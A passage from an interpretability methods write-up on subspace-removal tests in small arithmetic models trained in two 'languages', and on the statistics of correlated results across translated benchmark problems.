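| Same language, separately trained model | 0.1 points | 22.9 points |
| Random | 0.1 points | 23.4 points |

Each language therefore depends on almost the same directions as the other.

The separately trained model is a control because its subspace is found by the same procedure in a network that solves the same problems. If removing any subspace found this way caused the damage, removing this one would too. The control also shows how much overlap to expect just because two sets of states represent the same answers. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the two languages in one addition-only model scored 0.944. The same language in two separately trained models scored 0.216, and random subspaces scored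 0.211. Sharing a task therefore isn't enough to explain the overlap between the two languages, which comes from their sharing a network.

However, neither control matches the amount removed, because eight random directions out of 128 contain on average only 6% of a vector's squared length, and the separately trained subspace overlaps the model's own subspace barely more than a random one does. The second column shows that removing unrelated directions can also hurt performance.

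The two languages shared a subspace without sharing a representation. When training covered only addition, the researchers could read answers in one language with the output tokens of the other in just 1.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% for guessing. A clock with five hours shows how this can happen. Suppose the first language puts each number n at hour n, and the second puts it at hour 2n. The second language then has 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at hours 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3. Adding hours works in both languages. In the second, 1 + 2 becomes 2 + 4 = 6, which is hour 1, the place of the number 3. Removing the circle ruins addition in both languages because both use it, but someone who read the second language with the labels of the first would take this 3 for a 1.

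Learning to name the larger of two numbers constrains this arrangement. In the first language, the larger of the numbers at hours 4 and 1 is at hour 4. In the second, those hours hold 2 and 3, so the larger is at hour 1, and the same rule for hours can't work in both languages. In the models that learned this task as well as addition, the average cosine between the vectors for the same answer in the two languages rose from 0.015 to 0.843. Reading across languages improved only to 12.5%. But a classifier trained in one language to recognize whether a sum is zero reached 77.8% accuracy in the other, compared with 49.4% for models trained on addition alone. Guessing would give 50%.

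Removal and overlap tests therefore can't show that a model represents a problem the same way in two languages. Showing that requires a probe that transfers between the languages or a successful swap. The experiment uses tiny models and never removes a language subspace, so it can't show whether real language models separate reasoning from language. It does show that the answer may depend on what a model has learned as well as on its architecture.

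The coordinates of a residual stream depend on the random weights that training started from, so a basis U from one model can't be used to test a claim on another that was trained separately. Researchers have to repeat the whole procedure in each model and compare the outcomes, such as capture or joint accuracy. Gidi and colleagues follow the same rule and never compare the positions of attention heads between models.

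Models that share a starting point provide a weaker test than separately trained models, because they may have inherited the same peculiarities. Eight of the ten models that Zhao and colleagues edited belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or started from a Qwen model, so the ten results are not all independent.

### Few languages, and the same problems in each

Translations complicate the statistics too. A problem that is hard in French is usually hard in German, so eleven responses to one problem contain less information than responses to eleven different problems. If the results for any two languages have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over m languages is larger than for independent results by a factor of

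1 + (m − 1)ρ

With eleven languages and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 4. The 2,750 responses on MGSM then give only as much precision as about 690 independent ones, so the margin of error is twice what it would be if all the responses were independent.

Resampling whole problems accounts for this. Each resample draws 250 problems at random from the original 250, allowing repeats, and includes all eleven versions of each, with and without the edit. Recomputing the gain for each of a thousand resamples gives a range of plausible values. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used this method to compare languages. In Qwen3-4B, the AUROC of the solvability probe was 3.8 points higher in English than in Greek, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.5 points. The difference between French and Greek was not significant in any model.

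This interval describes what to expect from other problems in the same languages, but not from other languages. Eleven languages are too few for resampling to be reliable, and they aren't independent. If each language's result were a separate coin toss, the probability that removal would help in all eleven by chance would be 1 in 2,048. If results within a language family always rose or fell together, there would be only six tosses, and the probability would be 1 in 64. Tests that leave out one language at a time aren't independent either, because any two of the fits share nine languages.

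It is therefore better to report the result for every held-out language, hold out whole language families as well, and add more languages. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Civelli and colleagues translated their problems into 20 languages for less than $50.
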